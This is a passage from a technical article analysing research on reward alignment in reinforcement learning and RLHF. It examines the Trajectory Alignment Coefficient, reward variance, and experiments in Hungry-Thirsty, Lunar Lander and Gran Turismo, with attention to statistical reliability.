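An agent that stays at the water is always hungry but is thirsty only about a tenth of the time, so it earns 180 × 0.2 − 20 × 0.05 = 35. An agent that eats 29 times and spends the other 171 steps hungry and thirsty earns 29 − 171 × 0.05, or about 20. An agent that forages at the optimal rate earns 96 − 104 × 0.05, or about 91, if it is thirsty on every hungry step, and more otherwise. Under the third reward, the best behaviour therefore earns the most, but never eating earns more than eating 29 times.

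The first two rewards have a TAC of 1 on these four behaviours. The third reward orders four pairs correctly and one incorrectly, and the remaining pair is tied only under the task metric, so its TAC is 3/√(5 × 6), or about 0.55.

Discounting makes the middle of this ranking depend on when the meals occur. With γ at 0.99, staying at the water is worth about 15, and 29 meals spread evenly over the episode are worth about 9. If all the meals came at the very start, they would be worth more than staying at the water.

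Muslimani and colleagues report averages rather than what individual agents did, so this explanation of the failure is inferred from the numbers. An agent that has only wandered can gain 45 points by finding the water and staying there. It has to leave to do better, but if it forages badly, it may earn less than if it had stayed. Suppose the agent has learned to return to the water from everywhere, and the food is three steps away. To eat, it needs three random moves toward the food and a random attempt to eat, all in a row. Even at the highest exploration rate, an ε of 0.15, the chance of this is (0.15/6)⁴, or about 1 in 2.6 million, and the whole training run has only 2 million steps.

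Other results from the same experiment fit this explanation. All five reward functions that assigned a positive value to being hungry but not thirsty averaged below 2, while all the others averaged about 30 or more. In the closest comparison, [−5, 0, 3.25, 5] averaged 31.6 and [−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5] averaged 1.2.

A reward that trains a poor policy with one algorithm may train a better one with another. Booth and colleagues trained two neural-network algorithms, DDQN and A2C, on the similar reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] in the 6 by 6 grid. DDQN agents averaged about 46 steps without hunger per episode, while A2C agents averaged 107 in total across all 5,000 episodes. When they repeated the test with 30 agents per algorithm, the gap was smaller but still statistically significant.

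### Getting stuck on mediocre behaviour

Even a perfectly accurate reward can lead to such a trap. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) analyses policy gradient algorithms, which most RLHF systems use. These algorithms raise the probability of outputs that score above the policy's current average. In the simplest case, the update for each output is its probability multiplied by its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds that average.

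Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and all others have −1. The initial policy gives the best answer with probability 0.01 and the mediocre one with probability 0.2, so the average reward is −0.62. The push towards an answer is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. This is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best answer and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one, over 17 times as strong. As the mediocre answer becomes more likely, the average reward approaches 0.8, both answers' advantages shrink, and learning nearly stops.

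If the designer wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, training reinforces only the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that, as the best answer becomes rarer in the initial policy, this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time. But the ratio between their bounds on training time with and without the error grows slowly. Ignoring constants, it is only about 3 when the initial probability of the best answer is one in a million. The theorem assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and no similarity between answers. If the best and mediocre answers share features, learning one can help with learning the other.

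They also tested partial credit, a common way of making feedback denser. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave one point only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at first, partial credit could teach it only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both rewards usually worked. In some cases partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the initial success rates don't fully determine which reward is better.

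### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) identifies reward variance as another influence on the speed of learning. Reward variance is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the current policy's outputs for a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled outputs, so it depends on the size of the gap between scores, whereas pairwise accuracy depends only on which output scores higher.

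Suppose a policy gives answers A and B with equal probability, and A is better. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, while another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both models are perfectly accurate because they rank A above B, but their reward variances are 0.0001 and 0.16. Language models use a softmax function to convert numbers called logits into output probabilities. Raising A's logit increases the expected reward at a rate of p(1 − p) times the difference in scores, where p is A's probability. This rate, the gradient used to update the policy, is 0.005 under the first model and 0.2 under the second, which is 40 times as large.

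Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is an average over the training prompts under the initial policy. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The theorem covers the true reward as well as the reward model's own score, and it holds regardless of accuracy. When the variance is low, the gradient (the slope that training follows) is nearly flat. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are then small too, so the gradient can't quickly become steep as training proceeds.

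The theorem gives only a minimum training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. It assumes bounded rewards, a softmax policy, exact gradients and extremely small training steps. In practice, algorithms estimate the gradient from samples.

Another theorem shows that for any initial policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes a given improvement in true reward take arbitrarily long, while some almost completely inaccurate one achieves it much faster. The accurate model is slow because it gives nearly equal scores to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce, even though it ranks every output correctly. The inaccurate model gives one good output a much higher score than the rest, but ranks nearly all the others wrongly. A further theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the initial policy, because a model may clearly separate the outputs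 of one policy but not those of another. Both theorems assume that each output has its own logit, so learning about one output doesn't directly affect similar ones, whereas in a neural network it does.

Multiplying all the rewards by a large number would solve this problem if the gradients were exact, but when they are estimated, it also amplifies the noise. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling did not change their results. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) instead adjusts a given model's rewards to increase their variance, and builds this adjustment into a training algorithm.

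A sparse reward is an extreme case of low variance. Under [0, 0, 1, 1], nearly all of an untrained agent's episodes have a return of zero. The theorem doesn't cover the Hungry-Thirsty runs, because Q-learning and similar algorithms aren't policy gradient methods, but Razin and colleagues say their analysis extends to any environment where the policy uses a softmax.

### Testing reward variance in language models

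Razin and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on pairs of answers ranked by its scores, varying the share of prompts for which the pairs were on-policy, or written by the initial policy. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between the true rewards while keeping their order. They then put all the rewards on the same scale.

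| Reward | Variance | Accuracy, on-policy pairs | Accuracy, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the learned models even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. Across the six reward models, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward after one epoch was 0.83. The correlation for accuracy was −0.28 when measured on on-policy pairs and −0.51 on the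 other pairs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

The experiment used only six reward models, and Razin and colleagues built one of them specifically to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. They acknowledge that the relationship between accuracy and performance can change with the choice of reward models. The experiment shows that an accurate reward can be slow to learn from, but it doesn't show that accuracy is generally harmful.

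The advantage of high variance was also temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner for policies trained on the learned reward models than for policies trained on the true reward, and it sometimes fell because of over-optimisation. Accurate models usually changed the policy less for the same gain in true reward.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between language models and wasn't always the most accurate. Variance alone didn't predict the largest gain either. One reward model had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, it didn't produce the largest gains in true reward.

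A reward model's accuracy matters more when it isn't used for training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this, because the choice depends only on which answer ranks first, not by how much.

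## Do better-aligned rewards produce better policies in control tasks?

A direct test is to score the alignment of several rewards for one task, train a policy on each, and check whether ranking the rewards by alignment gives the same order as ranking them by policy performance. In *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment*, Muslimani, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) proposed the TAC and used it to measure how common and severe misalignment is in human-designed rewards. They also examined how misalignment affects training performance.

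*Evaluating the Alignment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* is a student poster from the same group on where human-designed rewards are misaligned in Hungry-Thirsty. Khandoker, Muslimani and Taylor sorted 10,000 trajectories by quality and compared each reward's ranking with the true reward's. Only 5% of the rewards were misaligned on the best trajectories, but 78% were on the worst.

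One possible reason is that the task metric treats hunger the same with or without thirst. In the worst trajectories, the agent is hungry at nearly every step, so the return depends mostly on the first two weights, which are for being hungry with and without thirst. A designer who knows that the agent must drink before it can eat may give a higher weight to being hungry but not thirsty, and the reward then ranks two bad trajectories by how long the agent was thirsty.

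This kind of misalignment can be harmless or even helpful. The best-performing reward in Singh and colleagues' experiments is misaligned in this way, with a difference of 0.04 per step that encourages drinking. But a larger difference can teach the agent to stay at the water. The poster reports no training results, so it doesn't show how many of the misaligned rewards would have produced bad policies.

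### Choosing between two Hungry-Thirsty rewards

In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the TAC helps people pick the reward that trains the better policy. They gave 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners a ranking of 12 Hungry-Thirsty trajectories. The researchers had produced this ranking from the task metric to stand in for an expert's judgement. Each participant then made four choices between pairs of reward functions in each of three conditions. In one condition they saw only the weights. In another they also saw each reward's TAC, and in the third they saw the TAC and a plot comparing the reward's ranking with the expert's. A choice was correct if agents trained on that reward had both higher final performance and a larger area under the learning curve.

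Participants chose correctly 65% of the time from the weights alone, 93% with the TAC, and 95% with the TAC and the plot. Both improvements were statistically significant. Without the TAC, 55% of participants did no better than guessing, although three people made no mistakes. Participants also tended to decide faster with the TAC, but these times don't include the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

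These percentages are indirect evidence about TAC. A participant could do well by always picking the reward with the higher TAC, so a success rate of 93% to 95% suggests that the reward with the higher TAC nearly always trained better policies.

Most of the comparisons were easy, however. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the weaker reward function had fewer than two steps without hunger in a 200-step episode, while agents trained on the stronger one averaged about 30 or more. The weaker function in each of those pairs gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, like the third function in the earlier Hungry-Thirsty example. A participant who rejected any function with a positive second weight would have got all 11 right without seeing the TAC. Only one pair, in which agents averaged 39.1 and 30.8 steps without hunger, required a finer judgement. The study therefore shows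 that the TAC can help people avoid a reward function that fails completely.

The 12 rewards that trained working policies allow a finer comparison, although the paper lists their returns without their TAC scores. A rough substitute measure of misalignment is the share of a reward's range that the agent can earn by only quenching its thirst. With weights [a, b, c, d], quenching thirst while hungry raises the reward by b − a, and going from hungry and thirsty to neither raises it by d − a, so the share is (b − a)/(d − a). It is zero for a perfectly aligned reward because the task metric gives no credit for drinking.

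| Weights | Share earned by drinking alone | Final steps without hunger |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] | 0% | 51.8 |
| [0, 0, 10, 10] | 0% | 49.7 |
| [−0.4, −0.5, 0, 1] | −7% | 44.3 |
| [−0.9, −0.7, −0.4, 1.1] | 10% | 39.1 |
| [−1, −0.05, −0.25, 1] | 48% | 37.5 |
| [−1, −0.7, −0.5, 1] | 15% | 35.8 |
| [−3.6, 0, −3.1, 5.4] | 40% | 35.5 |
| [−3.7, 0, −3.1, 5.1] | 42% | 33.5 |
| [−3.75, 0, −3, 5] | 43% | 33.1 |
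| [−5, 0, 3.25, 5] | 50% | 31.6 |
| [−1, 0, 0.5, 1] | 50% | 30.8 |
| [−5, 0, −2.5, 5] | 50% | 29.7 |

The two perfectly aligned rewards trained the best policies, and performance mostly fell as the share grew. This suggests that the degree of alignment matters even among workable rewards. The evidence is weak, though, because the share doesn't account for the third weight, several rewards are nearly identical, and the results for each reward had a standard deviation of 34 to 44 steps.

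The share also does not predict which rewards fail. The weights [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1] have a share of 24%, lower than most in the table, yet agents trained on them almost never ate. The sign of the second weight, however, separates the rewards that fail from the rest.

The exploration effect that Singh and colleagues suspected may explain this, since a positive weight could make waiting at the water look better than untried actions. Subtracting a constant from all four weights could make that weight negative without changing the TAC. The TAC therefore can't reflect this cause of failure, even if the failing rewards in this study usually had lower scores.

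### Tuning eight weights in Lunar Lander

In a 2026 follow-up, Muslimani and colleagues moved from choosing rewards to designing them. In Lunar Lander, a simulated craft must land between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features. Four measure how distance to the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact change at each step. The other four record side-engine use, main-engine use, a crash and a safe landing.

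One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and picked the better video clip in 148 pairs. Eleven practitioners each watched 15 of those pairs and then adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. After every change, they saw the return that the new weights gave to each trajectory in a pair. Six also saw the TAC. The other five could still check each pair themselves, so the study tests whether summarizing the agreement in one number helps.

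The researchers trained five agents on each participant's final reward. They ran five late versions of each agent for five episodes apiece, for a total of 125 landing attempts per reward. An attempt succeeded if at least one leg touched down on the pad.

Agents landed successfully in 63% of attempts when trained on rewards from the TAC group and in 20% when trained on rewards from the group without the TAC (p = 0.042). The evidence for a difference is weak because there were so few participants. The 20% comes from one person, whose reward trained agents that landed 99% of the time. Agents trained on that group's other four rewards never landed on the pad. If one more person in the group had done as well, p would have been about 0.13. The test was also one-sided, so it could only detect a difference in the TAC group's favour.

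The TAC scores of the 11 final rewards allow a direct comparison with landing success.

| TAC | Saw the TAC? | Landing success | Main features of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | yes | 99% | very large bonus for landing, strong guidance on distance and tilt |
| 0.76 | yes | 100% | moderate weights on all eight features |
| 0.75 | yes | 60% | large bonus for landing, weak guidance |
| 0.73 | yes | 17% | bonus for landing and nothing else |
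| 0.68 | no | 0% | small bonus for landing, charge for fuel |
| 0.64 | no | 99% | very strong guidance on distance |
| 0.62 | yes | 100% | small bonus for landing, no charge for fuel |
| 0.61 | no | 0% | larger bonus for landing, charge for fuel |
| 0.42 | yes | 0% | pays for moving away from the pad |
| 0.41 | no | 0% | pays for moving away from the pad |
| 0.24 | no | 0% | pays for crashing and for using fuel |

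Kendall's tau-b between the TAC and landing success is 0.51. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance slightly less than 5% of the time.

The relationship is clearest for the lowest scores in the table. The three rewards with scores below 0.5 all have an important weight with the wrong sign, and agents trained on them never succeeded. Between 0.6 and 0.7, the score did not predict success. Agents trained on two of these rewards almost always landed, while agents trained on two others never did.

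Two rewards in that middle range are nearly the same. Both weight distance at −1, leg contact at 1, crashing at −10 and landing safely at 10. The one with a TAC of 0.62 has no fuel penalty, and its agents landed every time. The other, with a TAC of 0.68, subtracts 0.1 per step for each engine and penalises tilt more heavily, and its agents never landed on the pad.

The fuel penalty is a plausible cause. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 at every step can add up to nearly 10 for each engine, while a landing bonus of 10 that arrives after 200 steps is worth only 1.3. Crashing early may therefore earn a higher return than landing carefully. The same penalty may even have raised the TAC. When both clips in a pair showed a failure, the expert sometimes preferred a quick crash to a long hover because it saved fuel, and a reward that penalizes fuel use would rank those clips the same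 way.

The reward function with a TAC of 0.73 has a different problem. It is sparse, meaning it rewards agents only for landing safely. Agents trained on it succeeded in 17% of attempts, less often than agents trained on either of two reward functions with lower TACs.

### Training a reward for alignment

Manual tuning was slow, with participants changing their weights an average of 44 times with the TAC and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained rewards automatically on the expert's 148 preferences, ten with Soft-TAC, the smooth version of the TAC, and ten with the usual cross-entropy loss. They also trained agents on the reward that comes with Lunar Lander.

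| Source of the reward | TAC | Average landing success |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied with Lunar Lander | 0.62 | 100% |
| Learned with Soft-TAC | 0.81 to 0.88 | 70% |
| Learned with cross-entropy | 0.80 to 0.85 | 50% |
| Tuned by people with the TAC | 0.42 to 0.81 | 63% |
| Tuned by people without the TAC | 0.24 to 0.68 | 20% |

The supplied reward had a lower TAC than all 20 learned rewards but trained the most successful agents. The learned rewards had an advantage on the TAC because they were fitted to this expert's preferences. The TAC also reflects how the expert ranked failures against each other and preferred faster landings, while the success rate measures only whether the craft reached the pad. A reward can therefore have a lower TAC without making a landing less likely.

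The supplied reward is also easy to learn from. It puts large weights on changes in distance, speed and tilt, which work much like potential-based shaping. Shaping leaves the TAC unchanged only under certain conditions, which Lunar Lander doesn't meet because its episodes end at different times and in different states. These terms may therefore have lowered the reward's TAC while helping the agents learn.

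The cross-entropy results also show that a high TAC can be a poor guide to how well a single reward will train an agent. Average success was 50%, with a standard error of 16.7 percentage points. With ten success rates between 0% and 100%, an error that large is possible only if about half the agents always succeeded and the rest never did. Yet all ten rewards had TAC scores within 0.05 of each other. The researchers trained only one agent on each learned reward, however, so some of the failures may have come from bad luck in training rather than from the reward.

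The gap between Soft-TAC and cross-entropy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), and their average TAC scores differed by less than 0.01. Rewards learned with Soft-TAC did about as well as rewards people tuned with the TAC, and significantly better than rewards people tuned without it.

Muslimani and colleagues repeated the comparison in Reacher and in Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. They used existing data from seven people for Reacher and six for Hopper, each of whom had rated between 113 and 159 trajectories. They turned each person's ratings into thousands of pairs and trained separate neural-network reward models for each person. The table gives the average final return under the environment's own reward, where higher is better.

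| Task | Trained on cross-entropy rewards | Trained on Soft-TAC rewards | Trained on the environment's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −30.6 | −23.3 | −3.5 |
| Hopper | 991 | 1,011 | 2,540 |

Neither difference between the two losses was statistically significant, although the one in Reacher came close (p = 0.055). Policies trained on either kind of learned reward did much worse than those trained on the environment's reward. The paper gives no TAC scores for these reward models, so it's unclear whether they ranked trajectories badly or ranked them well and were hard to learn from. The comparison also favours the environment's reward, which was used for both training and evaluation. A policy could please the person who rated the trajectories and still earn a low return.

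The choice of rater mattered more than the choice of loss. In Reacher, the average return for Soft-TAC ranged from −13.3 with one person's ratings to −48.4 with another's, and the range for cross-entropy was similar.

### Driving styles in Gran Turismo

The same researchers also tested Soft-TAC in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. To train a fast driver, they compared recorded laps by lap time, which gave 1,429 pairs. They learned only the reward's weight for progress along the track and kept the rest fixed. They then trained agents to drive all 552 cars in the game.

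| Reward | Progress weight | TAC | Average lap time | Unfinished laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with cross-entropy | 0.5 | 0.965 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| Default | 1.0 | not given | 276.0 s | 5.0 |
| Learned with Soft-TAC | 3.9 to 8.2 | 0.97 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |

The better-aligned reward trained the faster driver, but nobody could have predicted the seven-second difference from those scores. Both learned rewards ranked more than 98% of the pairs correctly and differed on only a handful. Progress along the track is so closely tied to lap time that a reward with even a small weight on progress ranks most laps correctly. During training, that weight determines how much speed the agent gives up to avoid the reward's penalties, and the recorded laps provide little information about that trade-off.

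The advantage carried over to a second track, where no preferences had been collected. Agents trained there with the Soft-TAC reward averaged 135.9 seconds, compared with 137.4 for cross-entropy and 136.3 for the default.

For races against other cars, the researchers wanted one reward that produced aggressive driving and another that produced timid driving. Experts ranked 79 recorded races from most aggressive to most timid, comparing only races that used the same car, which gave 118 pairs. This time the researchers learned two weights, a bonus for overtaking and a penalty for collisions.

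| Intended style and loss | TAC | Collisions | Times off the track | Overtaking attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 0.56 to 0.69 | 19.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 0.77 | 24.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | −0.32 to −0.27 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Timid, Soft-TAC | −0.27 to −0.24 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Within each style, agents trained on higher-scoring rewards showed the style more strongly. The only statistically significant difference between the two losses was in how often the aggressive agents left the track.

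The timid rewards all have negative scores, yet agents trained on them drove as cautiously as the researchers wanted. The paper doesn't explain why, but the fixed parts of the reward, such as progress along the track, may favour the bolder drivers in the recordings. The learned penalty for collisions might be too small to reverse those rankings but large enough to change how an agent learns to drive. Whatever the cause, rewards scoring 0.77 and −0.27 both produced the intended style, so the TAC is more useful for comparing rewards on the same set of preferences than as an absolute measure.

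The way the researchers selected policies also affected the results. From each training run, they picked the version of the agent that best showed the intended style. They did this for every reward, so the comparison between rewards is fair, but selection had a large effect. Agents trained on the same default reward averaged 9.3 collisions when the researchers selected for aggression and 4.4 when they selected for timidity.

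*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses the TAC to choose which rewards to train on. A language model writes a batch of reward functions, and the system scores them against a vision-language model's preferences between earlier agents. It then trains agents only on the highest-scoring rewards. This can save a lot of computing, since a full training run takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The system produced agents that could compete with GT Sophy, an earlier racing agent that beat top human players. But it never trains agents on the rejected rewards, so its success doesn't show that they would have done worse. The vision-language model also picks the best agent in each round, and a person gives feedback on that agent, so the results can't be attributed to the TAC alone.

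## How much does the answer depend on the trajectories compared?

A TAC score depends on the sample of trajectories as well as on the reward. In Lunar Lander, two similar reward functions scored 0.62 and 0.68 on 148 pairs of clips, yet agents trained on the first always landed and agents trained on the second never did. A score is reliable if another sample of clips would give roughly the same result, and valid if it predicts which reward trains the better policy. A larger sample of the same kind of behaviour makes the score more reliable but may not make it more valid.

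### Can 12 trajectories stand in for 1,200?

Muslimani and colleagues used Hungry-Thirsty to test how closely scores from a small sample of episodes match those from a set of 1,200, which is more than anyone can realistically rank by eye.

To get varied behaviour, they trained Q-learning agents on the task metric, stopped training early and recorded episodes without exploration. They grouped the episodes by the number of steps without hunger: low (1 to 29), medium (30 to 59) and high (60 or more). For their user study, they picked four trajectories at random from each group, 12 in total. All episodes started in the same cell so that shaping would not affect the TAC.

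Without the grouping, a random sample from early training might contain almost nothing but failures, which would reveal little about how a reward ranks success. But grouping also makes most of the comparisons easy, because 48 of the 66 pairs formed by twelve trajectories combine trajectories from different groups.

The test used 54 rewards, the 31 that people had designed for Booth and colleagues and 23 additions. For each sample size, Muslimani and colleagues drew 50 samples and computed every reward's TAC on each one, using the task metric in place of the expert. They then used Kendall's correlation to compare each sample's ranking of the rewards with the ranking from 1,200 trajectories.

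| Trajectories in the sample | Average correlation | Standard deviation | Pairs of rewards in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.795 | 0.131 | 10% |
| 12 | 0.828 | 0.105 | 9% |
| 25 | 0.930 | 0.036 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 0.979 | 0.009 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.992 | 0.005 | 0.4% |

The last column converts the average correlation into the share of reward pairs that change places, ignoring ties. With 12 trajectories, that share is about 8%, rising to about 14% in a sample whose correlation is one standard deviation below the average. Using 25 trajectories instead of 12 more than halves the number of reversals and cuts the standard deviation by about two thirds.

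The conditions were favourable because the rewards ranged from perfectly aligned to disastrous, and a small sample can separate those more easily than it can separate two decent rewards. The task metric is also perfectly consistent, unlike people. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight people rated clips from Reacher and Hopper, and they often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. They also used anywhere from 4 to 12 rating levels. Some of the disagreement may reflect real preferences, since raters were told to favour slow, controlled movements in Reacher. Either way, scores based on one person's ranking of 12 episodes may be less stable than the table suggests.

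### The sampling error of a TAC score

A short calculation shows how much a score can vary by chance. Suppose the pairs are independent and have no ties, and the reward agrees with the expert on a share A of them. The TAC is 2A − 1, so its standard error is twice that of the pairwise accuracy:

standard error = 2√(A(1 − A)/n),

where n is the number of pairs. With 80% agreement, the TAC is 0.6 and the standard error is 0.8/√n. That comes to about 0.25 for 10 pairs and 0.08 for 100. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs.

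For the two Lunar Lander rewards, the formula gives each score a standard error of about 0.06, which is as large as the gap between the scores. A different set of 148 pairs could easily have reversed their order. Sampling error may be one reason scores between 0.6 and 0.7 didn't predict landing success.

Scoring two rewards on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in their scores. Suppose they disagree on 10 pairs out of 100, and the first reward ranks eight of those correctly, which makes its TAC 0.12 higher. Ten tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so the evidence is still weak.

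The formula is too optimistic when an expert ranks a small set of trajectories against each other. With 12 trajectories, each one appears in 11 pairs, so a reward that greatly overvalues one poor trajectory can order up to 11 pairs wrongly. A sample without that trajectory would contain none of those errors.

The expert's answers also overlap. An expert who prefers A to B and B to C must, if consistent, prefer A to C, so the third answer adds no information. There are about 479 million ways to order 12 trajectories, which is just under 2²⁹. A complete ranking therefore holds no more information than 29 yes-or-no answers, although it settles all 66 comparisons.

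For a reward that ranks at random, a standard formula gives the variance of Kendall's coefficient for N trajectories without ties:

variance = 2(2N + 5) / (9N(N − 1)).

The 66 pairs formed by 12 trajectories give a standard error of 0.22, about the same as 20 independent pairs would. If all 66 were independent, the standard error would be 0.12. The equivalent number of independent pairs is different for a reward that ranks better than chance, but the pairs are still not independent.

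An expert with time for 66 comparisons would usually get a more reliable score by judging 66 separate pairs than by judging every pair among 12 clips, but would have to watch 132 clips.

### Predicting the preferred agent in Gran Turismo

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* tested validity more directly, by checking whether the TAC predicts which of two rewards trains the agent that the labeller prefers. The data came from ten runs of the reward-writing system, each with four rounds. Every round trained agents on five rewards, and a vision-language model compared those agents in pairs, giving ten preferences per round and 400 in total.

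The score in this test differs from the original TAC. It uses the average reward per step in a clip instead of the discounted sum, because the clips vary in length and the races are very long. The labeller couldn't declare a tie, so the paper also uses a simpler version of Kendall's coefficient, called tau-a:

score = (2P − n)/n,

where P is the number of pairs ranked correctly and n is the total. This equals 2A − 1.

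When each clip's reward is averaged over its steps, adding a constant to every step's reward raises all the averages equally, so the constant no longer favours longer or shorter clips. Shaping can still change the ranking, because clips begin and end in different states.

The researchers drew random subsets of the 400 preferences and scored the rewards on each. For every pair of agents, they predicted that the labeller would prefer the agent trained on the higher-scoring reward. The predictions were clearly better than guessing only when the subset contained around 100 preferences.

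This result is unsurprising given the sampling error. Suppose that, in the long run, one reward would agree with the labeller on 80% of pairs and another on 75%, which gives TAC scores of 0.6 and 0.5. If their errors are independent, the better reward scores higher only about half the time with 10 pairs, and otherwise ties or scores lower. With 100 pairs, it scores higher nearly 80% of the time.

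The system itself had far fewer preferences when it used the TAC to filter rewards, with none in the first round and at most 30 in the fourth. The paper therefore concludes that the filter probably didn't help much.

Noisy labels increase the number of preferences needed. When ten people who knew the game labelled some of the same pairs, they agreed with one another 78.5% of the time, and the vision-language model agreed with them 74.1% of the time. If all their mistakes were independent, a person's label would be right about 88% of the time and the model's about 82%. A reward that ranked every pair correctly would match only 82% of the model's labels and score 0.64. Random mistakes would also multiply the gap between any two rewards' scores by 0.64, so detecting it would take more than twice as many pairs as with error-free labels. With cleaner labels, fewer than 100 preferences might have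 been enough.

The test also probably makes the predictions look better than they are, because the 400 preferences used to check them include the ones used to compute the scores. Training pushes an agent to do well on its own reward, so each reward will usually rank its own agent above a rival. If the labeller prefers one of the two agents, including this pair in the subset raises the score of that agent's reward and lowers the other's, which nudges the prediction towards the right answer. Scoring the rewards on some runs and predicting the preferences in others would avoid the problem.

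The agents in this test had also trained for only 300 epochs, whereas a finished agent trains for 1,500. A reward function that produces a good policy but takes longer to do so could therefore have lost comparisons it would have won with more training.

Similarity to one good reward can be a poor measure of alignment. In the same paper, how closely a generated reward correlated with the hand-designed GT Sophy reward had almost no relationship to where the agent finished in races (a Pearson correlation of −0.18, where a lower finishing position is better). Some of the generated rewards may have encouraged good racing in a different way.

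Kharyal and colleagues provide more encouraging but less direct evidence. Their method learns a reward from ratings. In simulated tests, its rewards generally had a higher TAC against the environment's own reward than those from competing methods. Across six robot tasks, policies trained with their method matched or outperformed the others. However, the reward and the policy were learned together in those tasks, so a better policy may also have supplied better trajectories for learning the reward.

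### Which mistakes can the sample reveal?

A sample of trajectories can reveal an error only if it contains the behaviour that the reward gets wrong. For example, the Hungry-Thirsty reward [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1] trained agents that almost never ate. Without discounting, it ranks foraging at the optimal rate first, staying at the water second, eating 29 times third and wandering while thirsty last.

Wandering and staying at the water are both failures with a task metric of zero, but the TAC depends on which one is in the sample. With the two eating trajectories and the wandering one, the reward ranks all three pairs correctly and its TAC is 1. If the trajectory that stays at the water replaces the wandering one, the reward ranks one of the three pairs incorrectly and its TAC falls to 0.33.

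The source of the trajectories affects which of these failures appears. An agent training on the task metric earns nothing for staying at the water, so its early failures will mostly look like wandering. An agent trained on [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1] has a strong incentive to stay there. More trajectories from the first agent would make the score more reliable but wouldn't make the error much easier to find.

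Trajectories from early training mainly test how a reward ranks bad behaviour, while those from late training test whether it ranks a slightly better run above a good one. Expert demonstrations cover the behaviour the designer wants but leave out whatever experts avoid. Random behaviour covers the area around the start but rarely reaches distant states. Optimisation may lead the policy to states that none of these sources covers, as it did with the Mirage reward in PointMaze.

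Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting trajectories from agents partly trained on several different rewards, from human demonstrations, or from policies that imitate people. Agents trained on different rewards make different mistakes, so the first option is more likely to include behaviour that a flawed reward would encourage. All 12 trajectories in the user study came from agents trained on the task metric, but the study still distinguished well between rewards that failed and rewards that didn't.

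A small experiment in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* shows that two rewards can match almost perfectly on recorded behaviour and still train different policies. The researchers took two generated rewards that had trained poor drivers and adjusted their weights until their values correlated almost perfectly with those of a generated reward that had trained an excellent driver. They then trained new agents. One adjusted reward trained a better driver than before. The other trained agents that finished in better positions but collided with other cars more often.

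The recordings for this adjustment were one lap from every tenth epoch of a single training run. They covered a range of skill, but they may have contained too few examples of the collisions that the new agents learned to risk. Alternatively, the correlation may have given too little weight to collisions because they accounted for little of the variation in reward.

A designer can also keep updating the sample as the policy changes. Kharyal and colleagues did this in their simulated tests by choosing clips from the agent's 50 most recent trajectories, with some from those that the current reward model rated highly and the rest from lower down. In two of the three tasks where they tried removing this mix, along with their schedule for requesting feedback, performance was about the same. The clips still came from the agent's recent behaviour, however, so the experiment doesn't show what would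 happen with a sample that stayed fixed. (In language-model training, the corresponding choice is which model writes the answers that people compare.)

### Is a broad ranking test better than training a policy?

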